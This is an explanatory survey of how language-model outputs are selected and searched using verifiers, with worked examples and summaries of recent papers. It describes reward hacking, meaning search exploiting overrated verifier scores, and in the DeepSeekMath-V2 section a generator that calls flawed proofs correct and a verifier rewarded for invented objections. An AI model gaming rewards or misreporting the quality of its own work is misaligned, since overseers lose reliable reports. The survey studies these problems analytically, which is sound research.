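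Majority voting is hard to improve on when the samples come from one model and nothing else distinguishes them. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that it is the optimal way to combine equally accurate votes. *Best-of-∞* (2025) adds that it is robust to reward hacking, since it has no reward to exploit. Majority voting is therefore the safer choice when the correct answer is common and the verifier is unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, it overtook the verifier after reinforcement learning improved the generator.

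Weighted voting usually beats plain voting when the verifier's scores are informative, according to *Best-of-Majority* (2025). But it still favors common answers, because with many samples it returns the answer with the largest product of frequency and average score. A correct answer that appears 2% of the time with an average score of 0.9 loses to a wrong one that appears 30% of the time with an average score of 0.1 (0.018 versus 0.03). *Best-of-Majority* proves that both methods can fall short of the best result by a fixed amount however large n is, even with exact scores, because a mediocre answer can outvote a better one that appears less often.

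Best-of-n is better suited to these rare answers, but only if the verifier's highest scores are trustworthy. *KARL* (2026) explains that voting suits tasks whose answers fall into distinct groups, such as names or numbers, while best-of-n scores each attempt separately. Best-of-n therefore also works for tasks such as theorem proving, where two correct proofs rarely match word for word.

### Choosing n, or limiting the scores

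Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how far best-of-n can fall short of the best possible result when the scores contain errors. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores over the generator's ordinary samples. For a problem whose solutions are simply right or wrong, one of their bounds on the shortfall reduces, apart from constant factors, to

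e^(−np) + √n × ε

The first term is roughly the chance that all n samples are wrong, and it shrinks as n grows. The second comes from errors in the scores. Best-of-n returns any particular solution at most n times as often as the generator writes it, so the mean squared error on the returned solutions can be up to nε², and its square root can be up to √n × ε.

The best n balances the two terms and is roughly (1/p) × log(1/ε). Best-of-n then comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any method can achieve. This doesn't hold in general for graded quality, where the best responses may be far rarer than good ones. In that setting, the best achievable shortfall is proportional to ε, but best-of-n may guarantee only a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01 when ε = 0.01. The user also rarely knows p or ε for a new problem, so a good n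 may be hard to find even where one exists.

Huang and colleagues proposed InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how strongly a high score can favour a response. It gives each response with score r the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β). The user chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1. Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.4 and the weights are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. Best-of-n would always return the first response, but these weights give the first three responses a 62.5%, 25% and 12.5% chance of being returned. The algorithm draws a fresh set of samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

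The largest possible weight depends on β and not on n, so a rare response with an inflated score can't dominate as the sample grows. On grade-school problems with a general reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy kept rising or levelled off. Users still have to choose β, and the ideal value depends on the size of the errors, which is unknown. The method also guarantees only a minimum accuracy, so accuracy above that minimum can still fall towards it.

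### Adapting to the problem

A fixed n wastes samples on easy problems and may be too small for hard ones. If the verifier only accepts or rejects solutions, sampling can stop at the first accepted one, because further samples don't raise the chance that an accepted solution is right. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, stopping early saved 5–25% of the budget with little loss of accuracy, and using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a point. *Best-of-∞* describes a similar method for majority voting, which stops sampling once the majority answer can be identified with confidence.

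Adaptation can save more when an exact check exists but is expensive, such as running a long set of tests. A cheap learned score can then decide which solutions deserve the check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, first worked out the best policy for someone who knows how scores relate to correctness. Let h(r) be the chance that a solution with score r passes the check, c₁ the cost of writing and scoring a solution, and c₂ the cost of checking it. The policy checks a solution only if h(r) exceeds a threshold θ, which satisfies

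c₂ × E[max(h(r) − θ, 0)] = θ × c₁

The average cost of finding a correct solution is then c₂/θ. Suppose writing a solution costs 1 and checking it costs 10. One solution in ten gets a high score and passes the check half the time, and the rest pass 1% of the time. The threshold θ is then 0.25, so the policy checks only the high-scoring solutions, and finding a correct one costs 40 on average. If it checked every solution, the average would be about 186.

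In practice, nobody knows h in advance. ADAP, an algorithm by Dughmi and colleagues, works in rounds with a growing budget. Each round adds new solutions to a pool and checks those with the highest scores, leaving unchecked solutions in the pool for later rounds. If a higher score never means a lower chance of being correct, ADAP's average compute is at most 154 times the optimum on any solvable problem. This bound is loose, but it holds without advance knowledge of the problem's difficulty. Dughmi and colleagues also prove that some assumption about the scores is necessary, since a correct solution could otherwise have any score.

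The measured costs were much closer to the ideal. On 27 competition mathematics problems, ADAP's average cost was about three times that of a policy that chose with hindsight how many samples and checks to use in each trial. On 83 programming problems, it was about four times. A policy with the same average cost as ADAP, but with fixed numbers of samples and checks for every problem, succeeded in 74.4% of the mathematics trials and 88.0% of the programming trials. ADAP succeeded in all of them, but it stops only when the exact check passes, and the test included only problems with at least one correct sample.

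An exact check also removes the ceiling imposed by false acceptances, because a misleading score can waste a check but can't cause a wrong solution to be returned. But for the mathematics problems, the check compared answers with published ones, which someone with a new problem wouldn't have.

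## Tree search guided by a verifier

With best-of-n, the generator finishes every solution before the verifier scores it, even if an early step was wrong. Tree search uses the verifier earlier. The root of the tree is the problem, each node below it is a partial solution, and each edge adds one step. A process verifier estimates the chance that continuing from a node will lead to a correct solution, and the generator writes more continuations from the nodes with the best estimates. According to *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), this can take fewer samples than best-of-n if the step scores are informative.

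A step is usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Wei and colleagues note that smaller steps allow more flexible guidance but make the tree larger, so searching it takes more compute. A language model can write the next step in countless ways, so the search samples only a few at each node.

### One puzzle, three searches

In the 24 game, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic, using each number once, to make 24. The numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6 are a hard case because the only solution is 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4). Suppose the generator proposes three first steps, and a process verifier gives them these invented scores:

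| First step | Numbers left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 4 × 6 = 24 | 1, 3, 24 | 0.6 |
| B: 1 + 3 = 4 | 4, 4, 6 | 0.5 |
| C: 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 0.75, 1, 6 | 0.2 |

Only C can lead to a solution. A verifier might well underrate C because it produces a fraction, and overrate A because it reaches 24 immediately, even though A leaves the 1 and the 3 unused.

In each round of step-level beam search, the generator writes e next steps for each of b partial solutions, the verifier scores all b × e results, and the search keeps the b with the highest scores. With b = 2, the search keeps A and B and discards C. It can't return to C, so it will fail no matter how many continuations of A and B it tries.

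Lookahead delays the choice between candidates until the generator has extended each one by a few more steps and the verifier has scored the longer versions. If the generator continues C with 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, only 0.25 and 6 are left, and dividing 6 by 0.25 finishes the puzzle. The verifier might now give C 0.9 and the extended versions of A and B only 0.1. But looking ahead three steps means writing four steps for every candidate, and the search discards most of them. Lookahead also fails if the generator continues C badly.

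Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* credits to a 2006 paper by Kocsis and Szepesvári, never discards a node for good. It repeats four phases:

1. Selection: starting at the root, move to the child with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), and continue down to the edge of the tree. Q is the average score from visits to that child, n is the number of those visits, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant.
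2. Expansion: the generator adds a next step.
3. Evaluation: the verifier scores the new node. In another version, the generator finishes the solution and the verifier scores the result.
4. Backup: every node on the path includes the new score in its average.

The second term of the selection formula grows when a node's siblings get visits and the node doesn't, so the search eventually tries steps that looked poor at first. In the example, the first three visits give A, B and C their scores from the table. With c = 0.5, the search continues like this:

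| Visit | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | New step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | **1.12** | 1.02 | 0.72 | 24 − 1 = 23 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.77 | **1.09** | 0.79 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.75 | **0.83** | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.77 | **1.02** | 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 | 1.0 |

A's average falls from 0.6 to 0.35 after its low-scoring continuation, and B's falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The search then tries C, whose average rises to 0.55, and finds the solution on the next visit.

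Language model systems vary these phases. Wei and colleagues describe some that also favour steps to which the generator assigns high probability, which would slow the search in this example if the generator rarely divides 3 by 4. The backup rule usually averages scores in mathematics, but in programming it often takes the highest score, because one program that passes the tests is enough. Searches in mathematics typically use 16 to 128 rollouts and a depth of 8 to 20 steps.

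### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a problem has one correct path of 20 steps, and the verifier wrongly discards a good step 5% of the time, independently at each step. The path survives a beam search with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the verifier instead judged only the finished solution, with the same error rate, the solution would survive 95% of the time. For the path to survive the search 90% of the time, the verifier's error rate would have to be about 0.5% per step. A search does better when a problem has several correct paths, since it needs to keep only one, but these are also the problems that best-of-n solves most easily.

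In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) looked for where failed beam searches went wrong, using rollouts to test whether each candidate could still reach the right answer. They attributed 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, to the verifier dropping every candidate that could still succeed. In the rest, the generator had not written any such candidate.

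Early decisions in the search are the hardest to get right because the verifier's scores are less reliable at that point. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that the correlation between a process verifier's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Discarding a good step early also does more damage, because the search loses every solution that could have followed from it.

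Search also seeks out the partial solutions that the verifier overrates. This is the overoptimization found with best-of-n, except that here the verifier can be misled at every step. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, modelled one round of beam search with n candidates, of which one is correct. The correct candidate is better than the others by Δ, and each score includes random error with standard deviation σ. The highest score among the wrong candidates is then inflated by roughly

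σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

Setting this equal to Δ gives a limit on the useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ = σ, the limit is below 3, which is too few candidates for a beam search. If Δ = 2.33σ, it is about 16, enough for four beams with four next steps each. These limits are conservative because the approximation overestimates the inflation for small n. With 16 candidates, it gives 2.3σ, while the exact average is about 1.7σ.

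Dalal and colleagues predict that search will do harm beyond this limit, but their model doesn't quite imply that. Beyond the limit, the best wrong candidate is expected to outscore the correct one. Even then, the top-scoring candidate is more likely to be correct than one picked at random, because all the scores have the same kind of error and the correct candidate scores higher on average than any single wrong one. For search to do worse than a random pick, the scores must systematically favour some wrong steps.

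Their experiments seem to include such a case. They ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One set of runs scored steps by perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it. Going from one beam to four left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points. Fluent mistakes are predictable too, so this score may be biased as well as noisy. With a process verifier trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, four beams raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. No wider beams were tested because one subject took about a week on a single processor with four, so the runs don't show whether widening the beam would eventually stop helping with the process verifier too.

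Beam search also loses variety. If the highest-scoring candidates all descend from one first step, every remaining beam contains that step and any error in it. Independent samples don't share steps, so an early error in one doesn't spread to the others, although each may make the same error separately.

### A random walk that can step back

In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) ask whether a search can tolerate errors at each step without letting them build up. They treat the task as sampling from the generator's correct solutions, each with the probability it would have if the generator wrote solutions until one was correct. Let V(y) be the probability that the generator finishes correctly from the partial solution y. If V were known exactly, one pass would be enough, choosing each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability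 for that step times the V of the resulting partial solution.

Small errors in the verifier's estimated values add up over a long string. In one of the paper's examples, the generator writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is correct if it contains no c. Suppose the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%. The one-pass method then writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters, but in 10,000 letters it amounts to about 240 extra a's, almost five standard deviations. Every string is still correct, but the method no longer samples the correct strings in the right proportions.

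In a second example, the verifier's score for a partial solution reflects every step except the last. A method that cannot backtrack has therefore already committed to a bad step by the time the score reflects it.

The proposed algorithm, VGB, can undo steps. From a partial solution y, it moves to a neighbouring node with probability proportional to these weights:

- for each possible next step, the generator's probability of that step times the estimated V of the result
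- for going back one step, the estimated V(y)

For technical reasons, the walk also stays where it is half the time. If the estimates are exact, the forward weights add up to V(y), and the walk is as likely to go back as forward. If y is overrated, its continuations will score lower than it does, and the walk tends to go back. In the 24 game, A scored 0.6. If its next steps average 0.1, then when the walk next moves from A, it returns to the start with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

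Errors in V for partial solutions don't distort the final mix of finished solutions. Let p(y) be the generator's probability of writing y from the start, and give the link between y and its parent the weight p(y)V(y) in both directions. A random walk that chooses links in proportion to their weights will, in the long run, visit each node in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished solution has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to p(y)V(y). If an exact check scores finished solutions 1 or 0, the walk visits correct ones in proportion to p(y) and never visits wrong ones. The estimates for partial solutions affect only how long the walk takes to reach these proportions.

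The main theorem bounds that time, assuming an exact check of finished solutions and estimates for partial solutions that are all within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. For solutions of H steps, the walk needs about H²(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors, for the finished solutions it returns to be close to the correct distribution. The walk may stop at an unfinished solution and have to start again, which brings the total to about H³ moves. Sampling complete strings until one is correct can take exponentially longer. In the letter example, a random string of 32 letters avoids c only about once in 430,000 attempts.

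The factor condition is strict. A partial solution with a true value of 0.2 must score between 0.1 and 0.4 if ε = 1, and no viable partial solution may score zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a verifier that gives 5% of good steps a score of zero, which would prevent the walk from ever entering those branches.

A second theorem assumes only that the ratio of estimated to true value, and its inverse, both average at most 1 + ε at each length over solutions drawn from the target mix. It doesn't need an exact final check or a bound on every estimate, but its guarantee is weaker. Except for a fraction δ of the target mix, the walk returns each solution with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of its proper probability. With H = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, a solution could be returned 38,400 times too rarely. The bound matters because it doesn't shrink exponentially with length, but it is far too loose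 for choosing a budget.

Ordinary training may not produce a verifier that meets even this condition. Training on rollouts minimises the verifier's squared error, averaged over the generator's own samples. Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee if the only assumption is that the additive error is small, or that the ratio is accurate on average over the generator's samples. They leave open the question of when standard training produces a good enough verifier.

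The researchers tested VGB on small tasks where they could measure the mix of outputs. On the letter task with a trained verifier, VGB stayed closer to the right mix than the one-pass method, and its advantage grew with length. On a task of completing balanced brackets, they compared it with methods that pick or sample among up to 32 candidate blocks, with a similar number of generator queries. No setting of those methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When a half-billion-parameter language model wrote Python test cases, VGB's mix of lengths was closer to the target, but its mix of data types was no better. The main experiments include no mathematics benchmark, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefits mostly required extra computation.

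### Search and sampling on the same budget

Snell and colleagues' 2024 work on how best to allocate computation to each problem became the usual reference for comparing search with sampling. Yu and colleagues report that their results match its finding that search helps most on problems of moderate difficulty. Later comparisons reach different conclusions about which method is better overall, partly because they measure the compute budget differently.

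Yu and colleagues gave beam search and plain sampling the same number of finished solutions and compared their coverage. Search led by a wide margin when each method returned one solution. Sampling overtook it somewhere between 4 and 16 solutions in the cases they describe, and by 32 it was well ahead on MATH. The table gives the difference in coverage for one generator, DeepSeekMath 7B, where a positive number means that search did better:

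| Verifier | Solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome verifier | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process verifier | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process verifier | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Search generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept, so it used roughly eight times as many tokens for each finished solution. With equal computation, search's early lead would be smaller and its later deficit larger. But coverage overstates the practical benefit of sampling, because someone without an exact check still has to find the correct solution among the 32. The test shows that search discarded correct solutions that sampling would have found, but not that a user would have got more right answers from sampling.

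Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of final answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with its matching process verifier on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search up to 71.9%, MCTS 71.2% and majority voting 71.4%. The differences between best-of-8 and the two tree searches were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more tokens.

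The verifier limited accuracy more than the search did. At least one of eight samples was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so correct solutions were usually available. In a search with one beam, which keeps only the highest-scoring next step, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 didn't improve accuracy (71.6% with 6, 71.2% with 20). The best of the tree searches was a version of MCTS that used only the scores of finished solutions, avoiding the unreliable scores of partial ones.

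Search did better in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026). With 64 verifier calls per problem on MATH, beam search reached 51.8%, compared with 44.6% for a majority vote over 64 solutions, 42.4% for a vote weighted by the verifier, and 30.6% for a single attempt. The weighted vote did worse than the plain one, so this verifier was apparently unreliable for scoring finished solutions but still useful for choosing steps. The budget counted calls, not tokens, and a call may cover one step or a whole solution.

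The verifier's training can matter as much as the choice of method. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared verifiers using the same generator and search, with four beams and 4, 8 or 12 candidate next steps per beam. The paper's own verifier did best overall. A verifier trained only on final outcomes remained competitive, though the larger version of the paper's verifier beat it by 4.9% on both test sets at 12 next steps. A verifier trained on automatically estimated step labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of next steps.

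### Sampling with guidance

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method between search and sampling. It gives each proposed step two scores: V, the chance that the step is correct, and Q, the chance that a continuation will reach the right answer. A step that only restates the problem may have a high V and a low Q. The method accepts a step with probability (V × Q)^α and otherwise has the generator produce another. After five rejections, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It generates five solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote.

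The exponent α sets how far the scores override the generator. Suppose one step has V = 0.95 and Q = 0.9, and another has V = 0.9 and Q = 0.6. With α = 1, their acceptance probabilities are 0.86 and 0.54. With α = 10, they are about 0.21 and 0.002, so the second step is rarely accepted. Even so, the five solutions develop separately, so an overrated step in one can't displace the others.

The researchers tested a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter verifier on MATH and four other sets, covering olympiad mathematics, science, common sense and logic puzzles. The tokens and estimated compute are for one MATH problem:

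| Method | MATH | Average of five sets | Tokens | Compute (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6% | 47.9% | 587 | 2.1 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5% | 56.2% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote of 25 | 80.5% | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Beam search with V | 77.4% | 46.0% | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Beam search with Q | 80.1% | 58.7% | 12,337 | 211.4 |
| Beam search with Q, then a vote | 79.0% | 60.7% | 12,639 | 216.5 |
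| Guided sampling, α = 10 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290.2 |

On MATH, the subject the verifier was trained on, guided sampling beat the weighted vote by only 0.6 points and used about 15% more compute. Its advantage was larger on the other subjects, where beam search with V could do worse than no search. On the science questions, beam search scored 44.8%, compared with 56.0% for a single solution. A majority vote among the same search's five final solutions scored 62.1%, so the right answer was often among them but didn't have the highest score. In smaller tests, increasing beam search's budget also made its results worse on the olympiad and science questions, but not on MATH.

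Guided sampling takes much more compute than a majority vote of 25 solutions, because the verifier is almost five times the size of the generator and reading solutions takes more compute than writing them. With the same compute, a user could take a majority vote of about 160 solutions. Going from 5 to 25 votes raised the average by 3.2 points, so 160 might not close the remaining gap of 6.9 points, but the table doesn't include that test.

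Fadeeva and colleagues prove that an accepted step follows the intended distribution if the scores are exact. But the proof only covers steps accepted before the fifth rejection, and they found that 46% of steps reached a fifth rejection even at α = 1. The results therefore depend heavily on the fallback rule, which is only approximate with a limit of five rejections.

### Search with an exact checker

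If a checker makes no mistakes, the search can safely discard branches, and a failure can provide more information than a low score. In *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the checker returns a conflict, a set of earlier decisions that can't all appear in any valid solution. The search goes back to the most recent decision in that set, skips the decisions made after it, and never tries the same combination again. Solvers for logic and scheduling problems have long worked this way.

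The paper's example uses the same four numbers as above. The generator starts with 1 + 3 = 4, then 4 + 6 = 10, then 4 + 10 = 14, which fails. The checker tries every way of combining the numbers left after the first step, 4, 4 and 6, finds that none makes 24, and reports the first step as the conflict. The search then returns to the beginning, where it can try 3 ÷ 4, whereas a search that undoes one step at a time would first try other second and third steps. But a checker that can do this could also solve the puzzle by itself, so the example shows how the method works more clearly than why it needs a language model.

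Song and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their search finds a solution whenever one exists. The checker must never reject a partial solution that could still succeed, every reported conflict must be genuine, and the final check must be exact. The number and length of possible paths must be finite, and the search must have enough time. The generator must also eventually propose every legal step, which is possible when it chooses from a list of colours for a map but not when it writes free-form mathematics.

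An experiment on 2,000 graphs isolated the effect of the search by using a simple program as the generator. The task was to colour each graph's points with three colours so that joined points had different colours. Every method solved every graph. With 30 points, a search that went back one level at a time needed a median of 223.5 checks, while CORE needed 134.5. With 36 points, CORE reduced the mean from 546 checks to 235, because the largest savings came on the hardest graphs.

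With language models as generators, CORE averaged 75.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and 84.2% with Qwen3-8B over five sets of mathematics, planning and programming tasks. Majority voting over eight solutions averaged 64.4% and 75.6% with the same models, using slightly more tokens. But CORE used feedback from a checker during the search, and majority voting did not. Sampling the same number of solutions and keeping one that the checker accepted would have shown how much of the gain came from the search rather than the checker. The guarantee covers only conflicts that an exact checker has confirmed, and ordinary word problems rarely come with a checker for each step.

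### When the model already backtracks

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length now do some of this search inside a single answer. They try an approach, detect a problem and return to an earlier point, so one chain of thought may contain several branches. The same model proposes and evaluates the steps.

Outside search is harder to apply to models that correct their own mistakes. Many process verifiers were trained on labels that stop at the first mistake or mark everything after it as wrong. Such a verifier may discard a chain of thought because of a false step that the model was about to correct. An estimate of eventual success, such as Q, suits these models better because a mistake that the model usually corrects may not lower the estimate much.

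The experiments above provide little evidence about how much outside search would add to long reasoning, because most used generators of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that write short solutions. Song and colleagues' results hint that the benefit shrinks as models improve. CORE raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 15.8 points over a single attempt, and the stronger Qwen3-8B's by 11.4. But each proposed step was limited to 128 tokens, too few for extended reasoning within a step. In the 24 game, where the checker is exact, the gains were larger for both models, at 31 and 27 points. An outside checker can supply facts that even a model good at reviewing its own work doesn't have, such as whether a program passes its tests.

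External search might also recover solutions that reinforcement learning has made less likely. Hong, Yu and Pan argue in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) that training on a limited number of samples raises the probability of the correct solutions that are sampled, which necessarily lowers the probability of correct solutions that are not. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 updates on a fixed pool of solutions. For each problem, the two most likely correct solutions became about 1.6 times as probable, while the two least likely fell to about 0.3 times their original probability.

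Their alternative leaves the generator unchanged and trains a verifier to estimate flow. The flow into a partial solution should equal the total flow out to its continuations, and correct endings receive 100 times as much flow as wrong ones. A partial solution with one rare correct ending can therefore keep a noticeable score even if most of its continuations fail. Using this verifier to choose among 16 candidates gave 74.6% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 74.7% for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

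On the hardest problems, where the trained model failed in all 16 attempts, the flow-based verifier reached 6.9%, compared with 2.7% for random choice and 1.7% for standard verifiers. The trained model scores zero on these problems by definition, so the comparison with random choice is better evidence that a suitable verifier can find rare correct solutions among an untrained generator's outputs. However, the result covers only one small model, and more than nine in ten of these problems remained unsolved.

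## Training generator and verifier together on written proofs

A written proof has no final answer for a program to check, so training a model to write proofs requires a verifier that can judge the argument. As the model improves, the verifier has to catch subtler errors. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that alternates between training the model and training the verifier.

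For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems and had a general reasoning model write and repeatedly revise proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

The verifier is generative, so it writes an analysis listing any faults before it predicts the mark. If s is the experts' mark and s′ the predicted one, its reward is

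1 − |s′ − s|

or zero if the output lacks the required format. For a proof that the experts marked 0, the verifier earns 1 by predicting 0, 0.5 by predicting 0.5, and nothing by predicting 1.

### Checking the verifier's reasons

A verifier can earn this reward in full by predicting the right score for the wrong reason. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts scored it 0. A verifier that misses this error, objects to a correct step and predicts 0 still gets the full reward, so training reinforces the false objection. A generator that relied on the verifier's analysis would rewrite the correct step and leave the real error in place.

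To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts mark the analyses too, judging whether each reported fault existed and whether the faults justified the predicted mark. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these quality marks, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. In the example, an analysis that scores 0 for quality now earns 0 instead of 1. They trained the final verifier on both sets of expert marks, so it can mark both proofs and analyses.

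On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted marks stayed as accurate as before. The verifier had been trained to raise these quality scores, so the increase shows that the training improved the measure it targeted. Expert marks for the analyses before and after training would have been better evidence that invented faults became rarer.

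### Paying the generator to admit mistakes

The generator trains on the verifier's marks. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. Let s now be the verifier's mark for the proof, s′ the generator's own mark, and m the quality score for the self-assessment. With the right format, the reward is

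R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The table assumes that m is 1 for an accurate assessment and 0 for one that denies a real fault or invents one.

| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, with the error identified | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with the gap identified | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5, with an invented gap | 0.76 |

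For a proof with a small gap, the generator receives a reward of 0.62 if its self-assessment reports the gap and 0.38 if it claims the proof is complete. Even with full marks for the quality of the self-assessment, the false claim would bring only 0.50. Repairing the gap brings the reward to 1, so the generator does best by finding and fixing faults before it finishes. Reporting the flaws in a flawed proof is not a better strategy than writing a sound one, because a sound proof earns more even with a poor self-assessment.

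However, the score s comes from the verifier, not an expert. If the verifier misses the gap and gives the proof 1, a generator that also claims 1 can earn the full reward, while one that correctly reports the gap and claims 0.5 earns at most 0.88. The reward therefore encourages the generator to admit only faults that the verifier can find.

### Labels without experts

Better generators write proofs whose errors take experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with extra computation:

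1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of them agree with it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest mark are confirmed, the proof gets that mark. If no analysis contains a genuine fault, the proof gets 1. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

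The procedure relies on the fact that confirming a specific objection is easier than finding it, and that many attempts are more likely than one to find an error. If each analysis has a 10% chance of spotting an error, at least one of 64 will spot it 99.9% of the time. If the chance is 1%, at least one will spot it 47% of the time. Writing more analyses does not help with an error that the verifier never spots.

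In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the new labels. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks found good agreement with expert judgment, but they give no rate. Even a high average rate of agreement could hide the most damaging mistakes, because a proof with an undetectable error gets the label 1 and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in systems where one model both labels the data and verifies the output. In those systems, the wrong labels that enter training are the ones the verifier would accept. The paper's main simulations use a simple classifier, so they don't show how large the effect is for proofs.

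### Sixty-four proofs, each with 64 analyses

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used the trained model in a search. Unlike the tree searches described earlier, this search revises whole proofs, using the text of the analyses as well as their scores.

The model first writes 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 in total. In each round, the search takes the 64 proofs with the highest average marks and pairs each with eight of its analyses, chosen at random but with priority for those in which the model found faults. The model writes one revised proof for each pair, which adds 512 candidates to the pool. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 of its analyses, or after 16 rounds. If every revised proof gets 64 analyses, a full 16-round search requires more than half a million analyses.

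Like Kong and colleagues' eight-pass checker, this unanimous standard rejects some valid proofs. If each analysis had a 2% chance of raising a mistaken objection, independently of the others, a valid proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time.

The same model, the final generator, writes the proofs and the analyses. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem in three contests:

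| Contest | Problems solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit for another | 73.8% |
| Putnam Competition 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The first two results reach gold-medal level. On the Putnam, a North American undergraduate contest, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The IMO result is the most reliable evidence of the three, because the other two contests took place in 2024, about a year before the paper appeared, and their solutions could have been in the model's earlier training data.

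DeepSeek's own experts also marked the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, using the benchmark's guidelines. The model beat DeepMind's gold-medal system on the basic half and was competitive on the advanced half. The other systems' scores came from DeepMind's paper, so small gaps could come from differences in marking.

Other comparisons in the paper depend on the verifier's marks. On 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas, with the final verifier judging every proof. This is weak evidence of better proofs, because DeepSeek's generator was trained to score well with versions of that verifier and the other two models were not. On 31 shortlisted problems for the 2024 IMO, marks rose as the generator revised its proofs up to seven times, and the proofs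 it rated highest also scored well with the verifier. The two sets of marks would also agree if the generator and the verifier had learned to miss the same errors.

### Written proofs in late 2026

Research mathematics has since been the harder test. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of its attempts were probably correct, but experts found an error in one it had been confident about. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that many mathematicians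 considered the counterexample the most significant AI result up to then.

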